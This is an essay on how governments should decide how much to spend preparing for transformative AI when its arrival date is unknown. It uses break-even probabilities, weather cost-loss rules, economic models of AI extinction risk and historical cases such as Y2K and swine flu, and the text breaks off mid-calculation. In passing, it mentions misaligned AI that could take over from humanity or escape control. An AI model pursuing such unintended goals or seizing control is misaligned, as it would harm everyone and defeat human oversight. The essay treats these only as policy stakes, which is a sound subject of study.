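# Deciding How Much to Prepare for Transformative AI When Its Arrival Date Is Unknown

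## The decision and the terms it needs

Preparing for transformative AI means spending money, time or political capital now on a technology whose arrival date nobody knows. It could come in two years or in forty, and some informed people doubt that it will come at all. Governments, companies and charitable funders still have to decide how much to prepare, because many preparations take years and most are worth little if they come too late.

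Suppose a government is considering an emergency AI programme that would provide staff who can test the most capable systems, secure facilities for them to work in, and a plan for the first weeks of a crisis. The programme costs $1 billion. It is designed entirely around today's AI companies, chips and methods, so it will be useless if transformative AI arrives more than five years from now. (Real programmes lose their value more gradually, since trained staff stay trained.) Ministers must decide this year whether to fund it. Their advisers know the subject well, but some take arrival within five years seriously and others think it very unlikely.

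### What would have to arrive

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gives three examples of what would count. AI would be transformative if it could take over from humanity were it misaligned (pursuing goals its makers didn't intend), if it had made half of all people permanently unemployable, or if it had doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress. These events could happen years apart. Ord's definition also shifts slightly within the essay, since his own forecast requires both the ability to take over and the doubling of progress. He chose this period because it works as a deadline. Most plans need to have produced results before then, and events will probably disrupt those that mature later.

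The more familiar term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, define it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. This definition covers what a system can do, not whether anyone has deployed it widely or whether society has changed as a result. The report, which language models mostly drafted and researchers at the policy institute RAND checked, treats AGI as a family of related concepts with considerable differences between them. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that it cites, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Two advisers whose forecasts are decades apart may therefore have different events in mind. But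 Sarma and colleagues find that substantial disagreement remains even when people agree on the definition.

Ord argues that terms this loose are still useful, though some commentators have concluded otherwise. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, and superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, to the clear air above it. Hikers climbing through the cloud see the haze thicken and then thin so gradually that they can never agree on when they entered or left it. They were still right to rope themselves together for the murky stretch and to bring cameras for the view from the top. The concepts work well for planning from a distance but badly at the cloud's edge, where Ord thinks AI may already be. He mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* which argued that current systems count as AGI. He would set the bar higher, but accepts that the matter is debatable.

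The threshold is precise enough for the ministers to decide what to prepare, but too vague to write into a statute as the moment when emergency powers begin. A statute needs a trigger, which is an observable event, named in advance, at which a plan comes up for review or changes.

### Timelines are distributions

People in the field say things like "I have a two-year timeline". Strictly, a timeline is a person's whole probability distribution over the date of arrival, and it is not obvious which feature of it "two years" refers to. A short note of April 2026, *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, discusses the possible meanings. Most people probably mean the median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not. They could also mean a conditional mean, the average date across only those futures in which AGI arrives. The plain average is unusable because anyone who gives even a 1%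 chance to AGI never arriving must include an infinite wait, which makes the result infinite or undefined. One reader replied that he usually thinks of the mode, the single most likely date, which tends to be earlier than the others.

These summaries can differ widely. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure among those who expect AI to match top human experts soon. Kokotajlo's distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. An official who hears "four years" will take it to mean three to five, and will overlook the one-in-ten chance that the wait exceeds twenty-five years. Ord also worries that if a named year passes without AI reaching that level, the public will write off the people who named it, even if they had said all along that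 a later date was more likely than not.

A funding decision depends on the probability that transformative AI will arrive during the period the programme covers. Two advisers could both give 2040 as their median arrival date but still disagree about the programme because one sees a 10% chance of arrival within the next five years and the other sees a 2% chance.

### What "short" and "long" used to mean

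Much of the public argument uses the terms "short" and "long" timelines, whose meanings have changed. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described the older usage in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025). Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought that extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years. They concluded that work on safety, security and international agreement should start at once, since it could take decades. People with "long" timelines saw no evidence that such AI would arrive in the next 30 years or so, and wanted attention to stay on present harms such as bias and surveillance. Toner notes that as late as 2016, one author needed 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

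By the summer of 2026, many of the timelines people called long would once have been called short. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) says opinion in the AI industry ranges from people who think superintelligence might be here in 2028 to people who think it is still 15, 20 or 25 years away. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation whose podcast Wiblin hosts, describes short timelines becoming popular across the AI world in early 2025, scepticism returning later that year, and another reversal in early 2026. Estimates seem to have changed less than the discussion did. Wiblin reckons that everything he saw in the first half of 2026 brought his own forecast forward by about one year.

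It is less clear how far the shift extends beyond the AI world. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Toner's opening, a reader objected that what counts as a long timeline had become short only among people in tech circles. The reader described a room of computational physicists who laughed when asked whether AI might soon do their jobs and answered "not in our lifetimes". The physicists may not have known the latest systems, or, as the reader also suggested, the technologists may not have known physics. The survey median of 2116 for full automation is another sign that some expert estimates extend beyond the industry's 25 years.

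The practical dispute has shifted from whether to prepare at all to which preparations to make. An adviser who expects transformative AI in 20 years has good reason to support slow work, such as training specialists or negotiating a treaty, and equally good reason to reject a programme that will be out of date in five years.

### Two mistakes and their expected value

The ministers make an error if they fund the programme and transformative AI does not arrive within the five years (a false alarm), or if they reject the programme and transformative AI does arrive (an unprepared arrival). Suppose that the programme would prevent $20 billion of damage if transformative AI arrived, which may be a small part of the total damage. The costs that depend on the decision are then as follows.

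| | Arrival within five years | No arrival within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Programme funded | $1 billion | $1 billion (false alarm) |
| Programme not funded | $20 billion (unprepared arrival) | nothing |

An expected value weights each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. For the two advisers, in billions of dollars, the expected value of funding the programme is

10% chance of arrival: 0.10 × 20 − 1 = +1.0

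2% chance of arrival: 0.02 × 20 − 1 = −0.6

Neither adviser thinks arrival within five years is likely, but if the first adviser's estimate is right, the government should pay for the programme. The break-even probability, above which the programme is worth its cost, is somewhere between 2% and 10%.

The same arithmetic applies to projects that pay off only if transformative AI comes late. Ord considered whether to write another book, which would need about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at roughly one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. If AI did arrive that soon, he would regret writing the book, but the decision could still have been sound. Likewise, a government that funds such programmes at a 10% chance should expect nine false alarms for every success, and a false alarm doesn't show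 that the decision to fund was a bad one.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

All of this took the 10% and the 2% as given. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for situations in which people can measure the odds and "uncertainty" for those in which they cannot. One of his examples of risk was the bursting of champagne bottles. A producer knows from experience roughly what proportion will burst, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost of business. There are no past cases of transformative AI from which to estimate such a proportion.

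*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 RAND study by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, describes deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that connects actions to consequences, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the outcomes. Ordinary uncertainty is less severe because advisers might agree on the model and lack only the probabilities.

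The uncertainty about AI timing looks like the deep kind. One open question Wiblin lists is whether training on tasks such as coding, where a computer can check the answer, also makes AI good at messier work like running a small business. Another is whether AI that took over AI research would speed it up greatly or soon run short of computing power. These are disputes about how AI progress works, and each answer implies a different distribution of dates. Experience hasn't settled them. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, and that the field has no set of resolved forecasts to score anyone against.

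If the ministers give every outcome an equal probability because they have no reason to favour any of them, the probability of early arrival depends on how they divide up the future, and their ignorance alone doesn't determine which division to use. If they divide it into "within five years" and "later or never", arrival within five years gets 50%. If they divide it into the 20 five-year periods of the coming century plus "later or never", it gets 1/21, a little under 5%. With the figures above, the programme is well worth its cost under the first division and makes a slight loss under the second.

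They still aren't free to believe whatever they like. In the Forethought essay, Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as though it won't because experts also find "no eruption" credible. He expects many government ministers to treat AI timelines this way. A minister who picks the adviser who estimates 2% because that number suits the budget makes the same mistake.

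### Preparation and pause

Precaution, in the broad sense, means making a sacrifice to guard against a danger before anyone has established it. It includes both preparation and pauses. Preparation builds the capacity to cope through testing, expertise and emergency plans, without changing the pace of AI development. A pause halts or slows development for a time. The two can overlap, since a compulsory test before release may delay a product for weeks, but a good argument for one can be a poor argument for the other.

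If the alarm proves false, taxpayers will have lost $1 billion on the emergency programme. A pause will also have delayed, for everyone, whatever medicines, products and scientific results the AI would have produced. A government can set up a testing team by itself, but a pause in one country may achieve little if developers elsewhere carry on.

Wiblin's position shows that a person can support preparing for AGI without supporting a slowdown. He argues that even if AGI does not arrive until 2036, the world has very little time to work out how to absorb it, which is a reason to prepare. Yet he was ambivalent for years about slowing AI down, and in 2023 he declined to sign a well-known open letter that called for a pause. He first said in July 2026 that the benefits of slowing were approaching the point where they would outweigh the drawbacks. He also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis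 Hassabis of Google DeepMind all want the world to build the capacity for a coordinated pause, in case later evidence justifies one. Building that capacity is preparation, and someone can favour it while remaining undecided about using it.

The calculation for a pause also differs from the one for the emergency programme. The programme does not change the arrival date, so the ministers can multiply by an adviser's 10% chance of arrival within five years. A pause is meant to delay arrival. If it worked, it would lower that chance, and the 10% would no longer apply. To value a pause, the ministers would need one distribution of arrival dates with the pause and another without it, and they would have to judge what people would do with the extra time.

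## When a precaution is worth its cost

The $1 billion emergency programme is worth funding at a 10% chance of arrival and not at 2%. Two quantities fix the point in between where it breaks even. F is the net cost of a false alarm, here $1 billion. G is the net gain if arrival is real: $20 billion of damage averted, less the $1 billion spent, or $19 billion. If p is the probability of arrival, the programme has a positive expected value when

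p × G > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + G) > F. The break-even probability, written p*, is therefore

p* = F / (F + G)

which for the programme is 1/20, or 5%.

Ministers who know this figure can ask their advisers whether the chance is above 5%, without needing a date or an exact probability. An adviser who estimates 8% and another who estimates 60% disagree profoundly about AI, but they should agree that this programme is worth its cost.

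### The rule in weather forecasting

Meteorologists call this calculation the cost-loss model. A fruit grower or a road authority can pay C for protection against bad weather or risk losing L, where L is only the loss that protection would have prevented. A false alarm costs C and a justified alarm saves L − C, so the formula simplifies to C/L, and the rule is to protect whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds that ratio. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits the rule to Thompson and Brier in 1955, and Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model to 1922.

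The ratios researchers have found in practice are low. Richardson, writing for the European weather centre ECMWF, lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A raisin producer should therefore protect the crop at a 4% chance of rain, even though most people would call that a dry forecast. A road authority should send out its gritters at a 15% chance of ice, but not at 10%.

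A yes-or-no forecast is no use to people with ratios this low. Carter assumes that a forecaster who has to choose will predict whatever is more likely than not, which suits only a user whose ratio is one half. In Richardson's example, yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead were worth nothing to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Similarly, an adviser who reports a 10% chance of transformative AI as "it probably won't happen" leaves out the probability ministers need to decide whether to take a cheap precaution.

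The analogy is limited because the rule minimises average expense over many similar decisions and relies on probabilities that forecasters have checked against outcomes, whereas transformative AI will arrive once, if at all. The lack of repetition matters little for a $1 billion programme, because governments take many unrelated gambles of that size and the gains on some offset the losses on others. The averaging argument is weaker when a single loss could be ruinous. For an operator with too little capital to survive a bad run, Carter describes a more cautious rule that calls for protecting more often than C/L recommends. In a more complicated version of the problem, using forecasts of cloud height at Seattle, the cautious rule raised expenses from 10.3% to 11.2% of the losses that protection could have prevented.

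### Preparing, pausing or doing nothing

Ministers usually have more than one measure to choose from. In this larger example, they can do nothing, prepare or pause. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, not drawn from evidence on real costs. Preparing costs $10 billion and a pause costs $400 billion. If transformative AI arrives, preparing averts $400 billion of damage and a pause averts $1,000 billion. The total losses over five years, in billions of dollars, are as follows.

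| | Arrival within five years | No arrival within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2,000 | 0 |
| Prepare | 1,610 | 10 |
| Pause | 1,400 | 400 |

In this table, "arrival" means that transformative AI would come within five years if nobody slowed it down. This definition keeps the probability the same in every row, and the $1,000 billion already includes whatever a pause achieves through delay.

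Preparing leaves the country 10 worse off in a false alarm and 390 better off if arrival is real, so it beats doing nothing when the probability of arrival is above 10/400, or 2.5%. For a pause, the loss in a false alarm (F) is 400 and the gain if arrival is real (G) is 600, so the break-even probability is 400/1,000, or 40%.

Ministers who could prepare instead, though, should compare a pause with preparing rather than with doing nothing. A pause costs $390 billion more than preparing in a false alarm and saves only $210 billion more if arrival is real, so it is the better choice only if the chance of arrival is above 390/600, or 65%. At a 50% chance, the expected loss is $1,000 billion from doing nothing, $900 billion from pausing and $810 billion from preparing. A minister who compared the pause only with doing nothing would choose it, and her expected loss would be $90 billion higher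 than if she had prepared.

The choice between precautions depends on how much damage each averts per dollar. Preparation averts $40 per dollar, so it breaks even at a probability of one in 40. The pause averts $2.50 per dollar, and the extra money needed to go from preparing to pausing averts about $1.54 per dollar. People often argue for precaution on the grounds that being caught unprepared is far worse than raising a false alarm. That is true throughout this table, since 2,000 is much more than either 10 or 400, but ministers can't use it alone to decide which measure to take. It supports cheap measures far more readily than costly ones.

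The $2,000 billion in total damage also doesn't affect the break-even. If arrival would do twice as much damage but preparation still averted only $400 billion of it, the break-even would stay at 2.5%. A disagreement about how bad unprepared arrival would be matters to the decision only if it changes someone's estimate of how much damage a given measure would prevent.

If preparation averts only a tenth as much damage, $40 billion, its break-even probability rises from 2.5% to 25%, and an adviser who puts the chance of arrival at 10% should now oppose it. The pause then beats preparation above about 41% rather than 65%. Someone who believes a pause would avert nearly all the damage, say $1,800 billion, should prefer it to the original preparation above about 28%. Supporters and opponents of a pause could therefore agree on the timeline and still disagree because they have different estimates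 of how much damage each option would avert.

Side benefits matter less than effectiveness. Sarma and colleagues point out that if transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2050, a country that began preparing in the 2020s will still have its testing facilities, technical staff and means of monitoring AI. If 40% of the $10 billion would have been worth spending anyway, the net cost is $6 billion and the break-even threshold falls from 2.5% to 1.5%. That is a change of one percentage point, whereas a tenfold error about effectiveness would move the threshold by more than 22. Ministers with limited time should therefore use it to find out whether the preparations would work.

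### Published calculations

Economists have applied similar reasoning to the risk that AI kills everyone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) started from the figure of about $10 million that American agencies use to value preventing one death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. As a rough comparison, he noted that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3% from Covid-19, though he doubts that anyone would call that amount optimal.

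In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which comes due at the end of a period of perhaps ten years. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is what a person's remaining years are worth, measured in years of present consumption. With deliberately low inputs, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so s is a little under 2% of GDP.

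The main calculation supports more spending. Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which no amount of money could remove. He also assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest, and he gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level of spending falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money could remove only a fifth of the risk rather than half. It rises to 29.5% if one future generation, equal in size to the present one, is counted.

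Jones's 1% is a risk of extinction, not the probability that transformative AI arrives. Someone who puts the chance of transformative AI within the decade at 10%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 10%, gets the same 1%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of them. In the remaining third it was nearly always zero, because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. His model also has a break-even probability, below which no spending is worthwhile. Under his main assumptions, he approximates it at about a third of one percent.

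The weak point is that nobody has data on how much extinction risk a dollar removes. Jones draws the figure at random from a range that runs from useless to almost perfect. The 8.1% is also an average of the best budgets for each simulation, calculated as if the spender knew which simulation they were in. A government that doesn't know has to choose one budget for all of them, and the average may not be the right one. Jones says in Gilson's (2026) article for Stanford's business school that he can't give the exact number. But his calculation shows that large sums can pass an ordinary cost-benefit test at a risk of 1% or less, provided the spending really reduces the risk.

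Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider the most expensive precaution, which is never to build transformative AI (AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people). In their model, a benevolent planner chooses for humanity. Without AI in control of the economy, consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever. With it, consumption grows by up to 30% a year, but there is some probability that the AI has the wrong goals and everyone dies at once.

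This choice fits the break-even formula. Let W₀ be the total value of the future without AI and W₁ its value with safe AI. Refusing to build AI that would have been safe loses W₁ − W₀, and refusing AI that would have been deadly preserves W₀. The break-even probability is therefore (W₁ − W₀)/W₁, and the planner should refuse to build whenever the risk of extinction exceeds this probability. With a discount rate of 3% a year and growth of 30%, the break-even probability depends almost entirely on the coefficient of risk aversion, which describes how fast additional consumption loses value as people become richer.

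| Coefficient of risk aversion | Highest risk of immediate extinction worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most estimates from individual behaviour are above 1. (One passage of the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table and summary give 0.28%.) If extinction were certain but delayed, the same planner would accept AI only if humanity had at least 196 years left.

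The dividing line is a coefficient of 1. Above it, the benefit of consumption approaches a ceiling, so extreme wealth is only somewhat better than comfort and doesn't justify much danger. At 1 or below there is no ceiling, and enough growth can compensate for almost any risk. Economists estimate the coefficient from ordinary choices, such as how people spread their spending over time. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that applying it to the death of everyone is largely unexplored, and they urge caution with the results. The 0.28% figure depends at least as much on this assumption as on anything about AI.

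Growiec and Prettner also ask what the planner would give up to remove the risk if nobody could stop AI development. With a coefficient of 1, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of all consumption, every year, forever. Even with a 1% risk at the outset and a further 1% risk fifty years later, the planner would give up at least 10%. Growiec and Prettner compare this with the roughly $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020 and conclude that the world underinvests colossally. They are probably right that it spends too little, but 87.5% is the most that complete safety would be worth, and no one can offer complete safety. Unlike Jones's calculation, this one has no term for how well the spending works, which is a good reason not to read it as a budget.

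### Whether the argument can justify any spending

Sarma and colleagues object that, taken to extremes, the asymmetry can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions, because someone can defend each added expense by pointing to a catastrophe it might prevent.

Part of the answer is that returns fall as spending on preparation rises. Suppose the first $10 billion averts $400 billion, as before, a second $10 billion averts another $100 billion, a third averts $25 billion and a fourth averts $8 billion. The first three have break-even probabilities of 2.5%, 10% and 40%, and the fourth would lose money even if arrival were certain. Ministers who put the chance at 15% should therefore spend $20 billion and stop. An official who wanted the full $40 billion could correctly point out that the whole package averts $533 billion and breaks even at 7.5%, but half the money would still go on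 things that weren't worth buying. Most abuses of the asymmetry rely on totals in this way, and the remedy is to judge each increase in spending by how much more it averts.

This remedy becomes less effective as the stakes grow. If every loss in the example were a thousand times larger, the fourth $10 billion would avert $8 trillion in losses and be worth spending at any probability above one in 800. As G grows without limit, p* falls towards zero, and any expense with any chance of helping passes the test.

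Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something worth far more. Pascal is almost sure the mugger is lying, but the mugger keeps raising the offer until the reward, multiplied by the tiny chance that he is honest, is worth more than the wallet. Pascal hands over the wallet because he always maximises expected value. Advocates of precaution argue the same way if they respond to every lower probability by proposing a larger catastrophe.

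When the probability of catastrophe is several percent, the case for preparing doesn't have to rest on the distant future. A raisin producer can reasonably act on a 4% chance of rain, and Jones's calculation supports spending 8.3% of GDP to reduce a 0.5% risk, even with no weight on future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley make this case for catastrophes in general. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, have argued that humanity should do much more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Shulman and Thornley reply that one prominent form of this argument would also demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today, so democratic governments can't use it to guide policy. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes than they do.

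However, even when transformative AI is fairly likely to arrive, the chance that preparation then makes a difference can be tiny. The $400 billion that preparation averts is an average, which could represent a 40% chance of preventing $1,000 billion of damage or a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a loss a billion times larger than $400 billion. The break-even probability is 2.5% in both cases, but only the 40% chance resembles insurance. Ministers should therefore ask how likely the whole programme is to make a difference if transformative AI does arrive, rather than judging each part separately, since one extra inspector will rarely be decisive even in a programme that works well.

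A precaution can itself cause catastrophic harm, which belongs in the calculation at any probability. A pause delays medicines that might have saved a great many lives. If counting those lives raised the cost of the pause in the running example from $400 billion to $1,000 billion, the pause would break even only if arrival were certain. In an earlier paper, from 2024, Jones found that fairly large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a later extension of that model posted for effective altruists, allows for economic growth from sources other than advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. When probabilities are several percent, people can use evidence to argue about such effects and include their estimates in F. At one in a billion, nobody can say whether a pause is more likely to prevent the end of humanity or to cause it,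 for instance by delaying a vaccine, so the mugger's argument supports both sides equally well.

Infinite values don't settle the matter either, because in Growiec and Prettner's results the right choice still depends on the discount rate and the type of threat. With a coefficient of 0.7 and a discount rate of 0.2%, the future without AI is already infinitely valuable, so the planner should never accept an AI that ends humanity at a known date, however distant. If the threat is instead a gamble on immediate extinction, both choices have infinite value and can't be compared. With the same coefficient, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, only the future with AI is infinitely valuable, and the planner should build it at any risk short of certain death.

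Acting sensibly on tiny probabilities therefore requires an additional rule, which the ministers don't need when the risk is several percent. One option is to put a ceiling on what is at stake. At $10 million per life, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $10 per person, and removing a one-in-a-billion risk is worth a cent, so the mugger gets very little. But near the ceiling, a catastrophe twice as large counts as hardly any worse, which many people find hard to accept. Another option is to ignore every probability below some cut-off. This is simpler, but the result depends on the length of time considered. A 1% risk over ten years is about one in 365,000 on any given day, so a government that applied its cut-off one day at a time could ignore the risk for the whole decade. The cut-off has to apply to the total risk over the period the policy covers.

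## What false alarms and late preparation cost

The values of F and G used so far are invented. Real ones are hard to find, because governments record what they spend on a precaution but seldom work out what it achieved.

In a report that language models largely drafted, Sarma and colleagues devote a chapter to what they call the asymmetry of costs. If transformative AI comes in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, they foresee dangerous systems in use without safeguards, high-stakes safety failures, chaotic regulation, and a country falling behind those with better plans. They argue that early spending on testing and expertise keeps its value even if AI comes late.

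The opposing argument is largely about the harm that rules can do. Compliance costs burden a startup more than a large company with a legal department. Barriers to open-source development concentrate power in a few leading laboratories. Badly designed restrictions can cripple defensive uses of current AI. They also deter research, a loss nobody can measure because the research never took place. Sarma and colleagues warn that these harms are easy to underrate because they are diffuse and slow to appear, whereas a disaster that follows a failure to prepare is vivid and easy to blame on someone.

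The list puts no figures on these costs, but it helps ministers see where F might exceed the budget. The emergency programme places no duties on anyone outside government, so its F is close to $1 billion. A law requiring a licence to train large models might cost little to administer but cost the economy many times more.

Late preparation can do harm even if nothing goes wrong with the AI. According to RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, present trends could force the European Union to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI systems and relative economic and strategic marginalisation.

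### The year-2000 repairs

Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s, many people expected widespread failures on 1 January 2000. The United States spent about $100 billion on repairs. Worldwide estimates range from $200 billion, the figure given by the American official in charge (Nextgov, *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says*, 1999), to $500 billion. Hundreds of faults appeared, including late Medicare payments and a degraded spy satellite system, but none caused serious disruption.

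The economist John Quiggin called the danger of the year-2000 bug exaggerated before the date arrived, and *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) argued that most of the money spent preparing for it was wasted. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only its critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. Neither suffered noticeably more than the countries that had spent heavily. Quiggin favored repairing the few systems that could not be allowed to stop and fixing the others if they failed. In American surveys, more than 70% of companies had year-2000 faults before the date, almost all without the public noticing, which suggests that his approach would have worked for most systems.

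In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem offered another explanation for why countries that started late had few problems. It said they had learned from countries that started earlier, and had done more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. Quiggin replied that, in that case, Australia could also have waited and learned from others. But waiting only works if some other country starts early. Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, compared the spending to fire insurance, which is worth buying even if the building never burns.

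Whether the decision was sound depends on when it was made. In early 1999, the Senate committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* reported faults in medical devices, water and electricity controls, and runway lighting. It also reported that companies were finding more work than they had expected, and that AT&T's cost estimate had risen from $300 million to $900 million. At the time, 2% to 3% of embedded chips (those built into equipment such as lifts) were projected to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had reduced the predicted rate to 0.001%. Many organisations had also begun their 2000 financial year without trouble. A consultancy had forecast that 35% of all failures would come during 1999, but Quiggin found no reports of any critical system failing.

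The Senate committee judged the whole effort justified, but it relied on testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999. That evidence supports inspecting systems and repairing the critical ones, but not continuing to check everything in autumn 1999, when the evidence had changed.

Quiggin thinks the incentives explain why so few people argued for stopping. An official who recommended fixing faults only as they appeared would get little credit for the savings and a lot of blame for any breakdown, while one who recommended full repairs could claim a quiet New Year as a success. Afterwards, hardly anyone checked whether the money had been well spent. Australia's official account ran to 17 pages and contained no cost-benefit analysis, and Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* says that the Senate's final report avoided any deep inquiry into the question.

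The comparison with AI has limits. In 1999 everyone knew the date and argued about the damage, whereas the arrival date of transformative AI is unknown. Also, fixing things after they fail is a good policy only if the failures are visible and repairable. Many faults in AI products are, but losing control of a very capable system might not be.

### Swine flu and COVID-19

In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of an influenza strain that resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic. The virus had spread among other recruits. Because vaccine takes months to make, President Ford had to decide quickly, and in March he announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Congress provided $135 million. No outbreak had occurred anywhere else by the time vaccinations began in October, and the pandemic never came. Clinics vaccinated more than 40 million people before the government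 stopped the program in December, after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one additional case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a review of the 1976 vaccination programme written for the government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for deciding more than they had to and for making no provision to reconsider. Ordering the vaccine in March could not wait, and the expense was small compared with the harm of another 1918 pandemic. Injecting people was a separate decision, and the government could have stockpiled the vaccine instead. Supporters of the programme replied that influenza might spread faster than clinics could vaccinate. This argument was strong in March but much weaker after eight months without an outbreak.

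COVID-19 is an example of the opposite mistake, preparing too late. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. In 2021 a panel set up by the G20 asked for an extra $15 billion a year in international funding for pandemic preparedness. A century of that spending would cost $1.5 trillion, or about $100,000 per death. If it prevented a tenth of the deaths in one such pandemic, it would cost $1 million per life saved, a tenth of the value American agencies use. On those figures, governments should have been spending the money before 2020, because they already knew that pandemics recur.

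But preparation has to suit the danger. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain first and second for preparedness, and both later had higher Covid-19 death rates than many countries ranked below them. Britain's public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans were for influenza. Two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had appeared before Covid-19, so planners could have seen the gap at the time. The ministers' emergency programme, designed around today's AI companies, chips and methods, could fail in the same way even if transformative AI arrives within five years.

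### What a false alarm does to trust

Neustadt and Fineberg also faulted the swine flu officials for paying too little attention to the long-term credibility of their institutions. Researchers have tried to measure the harm from lost credibility using American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter analysed tornadoes in the contiguous United States from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher proportion of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that proportion was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

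Surveys have found less evidence that people ignore warnings after false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their impressions were unrelated to their own county's record. Neither the county's false-alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether they would take shelter. Casualty figures don't depend on people's accounts of their own behaviour, as surveys do, but places with many false alarms may differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not allow for. The cry-wolf effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

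Even a modest effect would matter to the ministers. Suppose a false alarm made a later government 20 percentage points less likely to fund another programme with a net value of $5 billion. That would add $1 billion to F and raise the break-even probability from 5% to about 9.5% (2/21). The adviser who estimates 10% would still narrowly recommend the programme.

The amount of trust lost after a false alarm also depends on what people thought they had been told. In the Forethought essay, Ord fears a backlash against people who name a year. He expects some of it in 2027, because so many people heard of the scenario *AI 2027* and so many media outlets reported it as a sharp prediction, although it was meant as an illustration. He thinks people who work on catastrophic risks from AI may have lost much of their influence by 2035 if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then. He therefore advises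 them to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if transformative AI comes late. Ministers who present the programme as insurance against a one-in-ten chance have less to fear if five years pass without transformative AI than ministers who announce that it is coming.

### Delay as a cost in lives

A pause in AI development would delay new medicines, and some people would die waiting for them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make the risk of extinction from AI a serious subject. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

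His simplest model compares two life expectancies. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

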